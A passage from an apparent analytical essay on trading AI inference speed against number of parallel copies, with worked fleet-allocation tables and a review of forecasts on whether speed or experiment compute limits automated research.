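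This exponent can be converted into a parallelisation penalty using λ = 1 ÷ (α + 1), because both express how many slow copies a fast one is worth. An α of 3 corresponds to a λ of 0.25, and at that λ the B300 operator should choose 200 tokens per second. Buyers in 2024 seem to have valued speed far more than any of the research models implies they should.

There are good reasons not to rely on this value of α. Erdil inferred it from his own cost model, so an error in the costs becomes an error in α. He gives 3 in the text but 4 in some table captions. A value of 4 would make a token at double speed worth 16 times as much. He also assumes that tokens of different speeds are perfect substitutes, so enough slow tokens can always replace a fast one. That assumption fails for a job with a deadline that no slow copy can meet.

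The assumption of a single typical customer is the weakest part. A customer with an α of 3 would value tokens delivered 2.5 times as fast almost 16 times as much. Fast mode costs only twice as much, so if all customers were like this, nobody would choose standard service. If fast mode delivers its full advertised speed, customers who find standard service the better deal have an α below about 0.76. Many customers in 2024 were probably people watching an answer appear on a screen, and their impatience tells us little about how much speed is worth for an agent that works overnight.

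### Mostly slow, partly fast

An operator can run different copies at different speeds. In many projects, a lead agent plans the work, hands it out and merges the results while the other agents wait. A small pool of fast copies can serve the lead agent while slow copies do everything else.

Suppose in each cycle the lead writes 30,000 tokens and the team then writes 320 million in parallel. The project has 1,000 B300s, and the team's work divides evenly among any number of copies. The operator can run all the chips at 50 tokens per second, all at 200, or 5 per cent at 200 and the rest at 50.

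| Fleet | Lead's step | Team's step | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 50 tokens per second | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 5% at 200, the rest at 50 | 2.5 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 13 minutes |
| All at 200 tokens per second | 2.5 minutes | 163 minutes | 165 minutes |

The fast pool uses 50 GPUs and runs about eight copies. It replaces about 530 of the nearly 11,000 slow copies and shortens the cycle by 35 per cent. The trade is worthwhile whenever the lead writes more than about 2,100 tokens per cycle.

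A larger pool would be worse. With 20 per cent of the chips, it would run about 33 fast copies, but the project has only one lead, and the cycle would lengthen to 15 minutes. The pool should therefore be just big enough to cover the steps that hold up others. Eight fast copies could serve the leads of eight projects that plan at the same time.

The gain also depends on the team having nothing else to do while the lead plans. If the slow copies can switch to another project in the meantime, the fast pool cuts total output by about 5 per cent, though each project still finishes sooner. Moving a session between the pools can also add work, since the new pool may have to reprocess the session's whole context.

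Kim and colleagues' results support this arrangement, because the coordinator that limited the spread of errors had to check the work of all the other copies. Such a coordinator easily becomes the slowest step, and it is one of the few places where a fast copy speeds up all the others.

### Is speed the decisive advantage?

Some forecasters see speed as the greatest advantage of AI labour. Research proceeds in rounds, each building on the best ideas of the last. Adding researchers may produce a better idea in each round, but only working faster fits more rounds into a year. Davidson and Houlden consider AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times faster. They assume that thinking and computing power for experiments each account for half of software progress. In their simple model, the extra copies make progress 2.8 times faster, while the extra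 speed makes it 5.5 times faster.

On real chips, a 30-fold increase in speed is harder to get than a 30-fold increase in copies, although that comparison treats them as equally available. The B300 operator gets 6.7 times the speed but can run only 1/132 as many copies. Dean weighted speed and copies about equally for 2027, but expected a slight shift towards speed in 2028, when additional copies would add less and hardware suited to fast service would be widespread.

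The opposing view is that experiments and outside events set the pace. Trammell notes that experiments contain steps that must run in order. For example, *GATE*'s documentation explains that a training run must put a model's weights through a sequence of updates, each starting from the result of the last. More chips allow more runs side by side, but a researcher who thinks faster doesn't shorten any of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that research also involves physical experiments and tinkering.

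How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's model it always can, at a declining rate, so unlimited speed would bring unlimited progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses a more general formula, in which thinking may replace experiments less easily. For example, if thinking and experiments start with equal weight and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, even infinitely fast thinkers can only double the research effort that a fixed amount of computing power supports.

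AI Futures (2025) expects such a bottleneck, with further improvements in automated coding mattering less as computing power for experiments runs short. Skill at choosing experiments would then matter more than the speed of writing them. Dean accordingly forecasts that the share of the leading company's compute used for experiments will rise from 4 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in late 2027. The share used to run AI researchers rises from 1 per cent in 2024 to 6 per cent in early 2027 and then stays there, because a larger share would add to already plentiful AI labour and leave too little compute for experiments.

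Computing power may be less of a bottleneck than this suggests. According to Forethought, researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought that a tenfold cut in their computing power would slow their progress by only 40 per cent. That implies an exponent of about 0.22 on computing power, compared with the 0.5 that Davidson and Houlden assume. But these are opinions from researchers who had not experienced such a cut, and they concern losing computing power, not giving a fixed amount to far faster thinkers.

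How much speed is worth buying depends on how long a project's experiments take to run. If an experiment takes 10 hours to run and preparing it would take a human 40 hours, raising the model from ten to 50 times human speed shortens the cycle only from 14 hours to 10.8. Past ten times human speed, the operator of such a project would probably gain more by using the chips to run several experiments at once.
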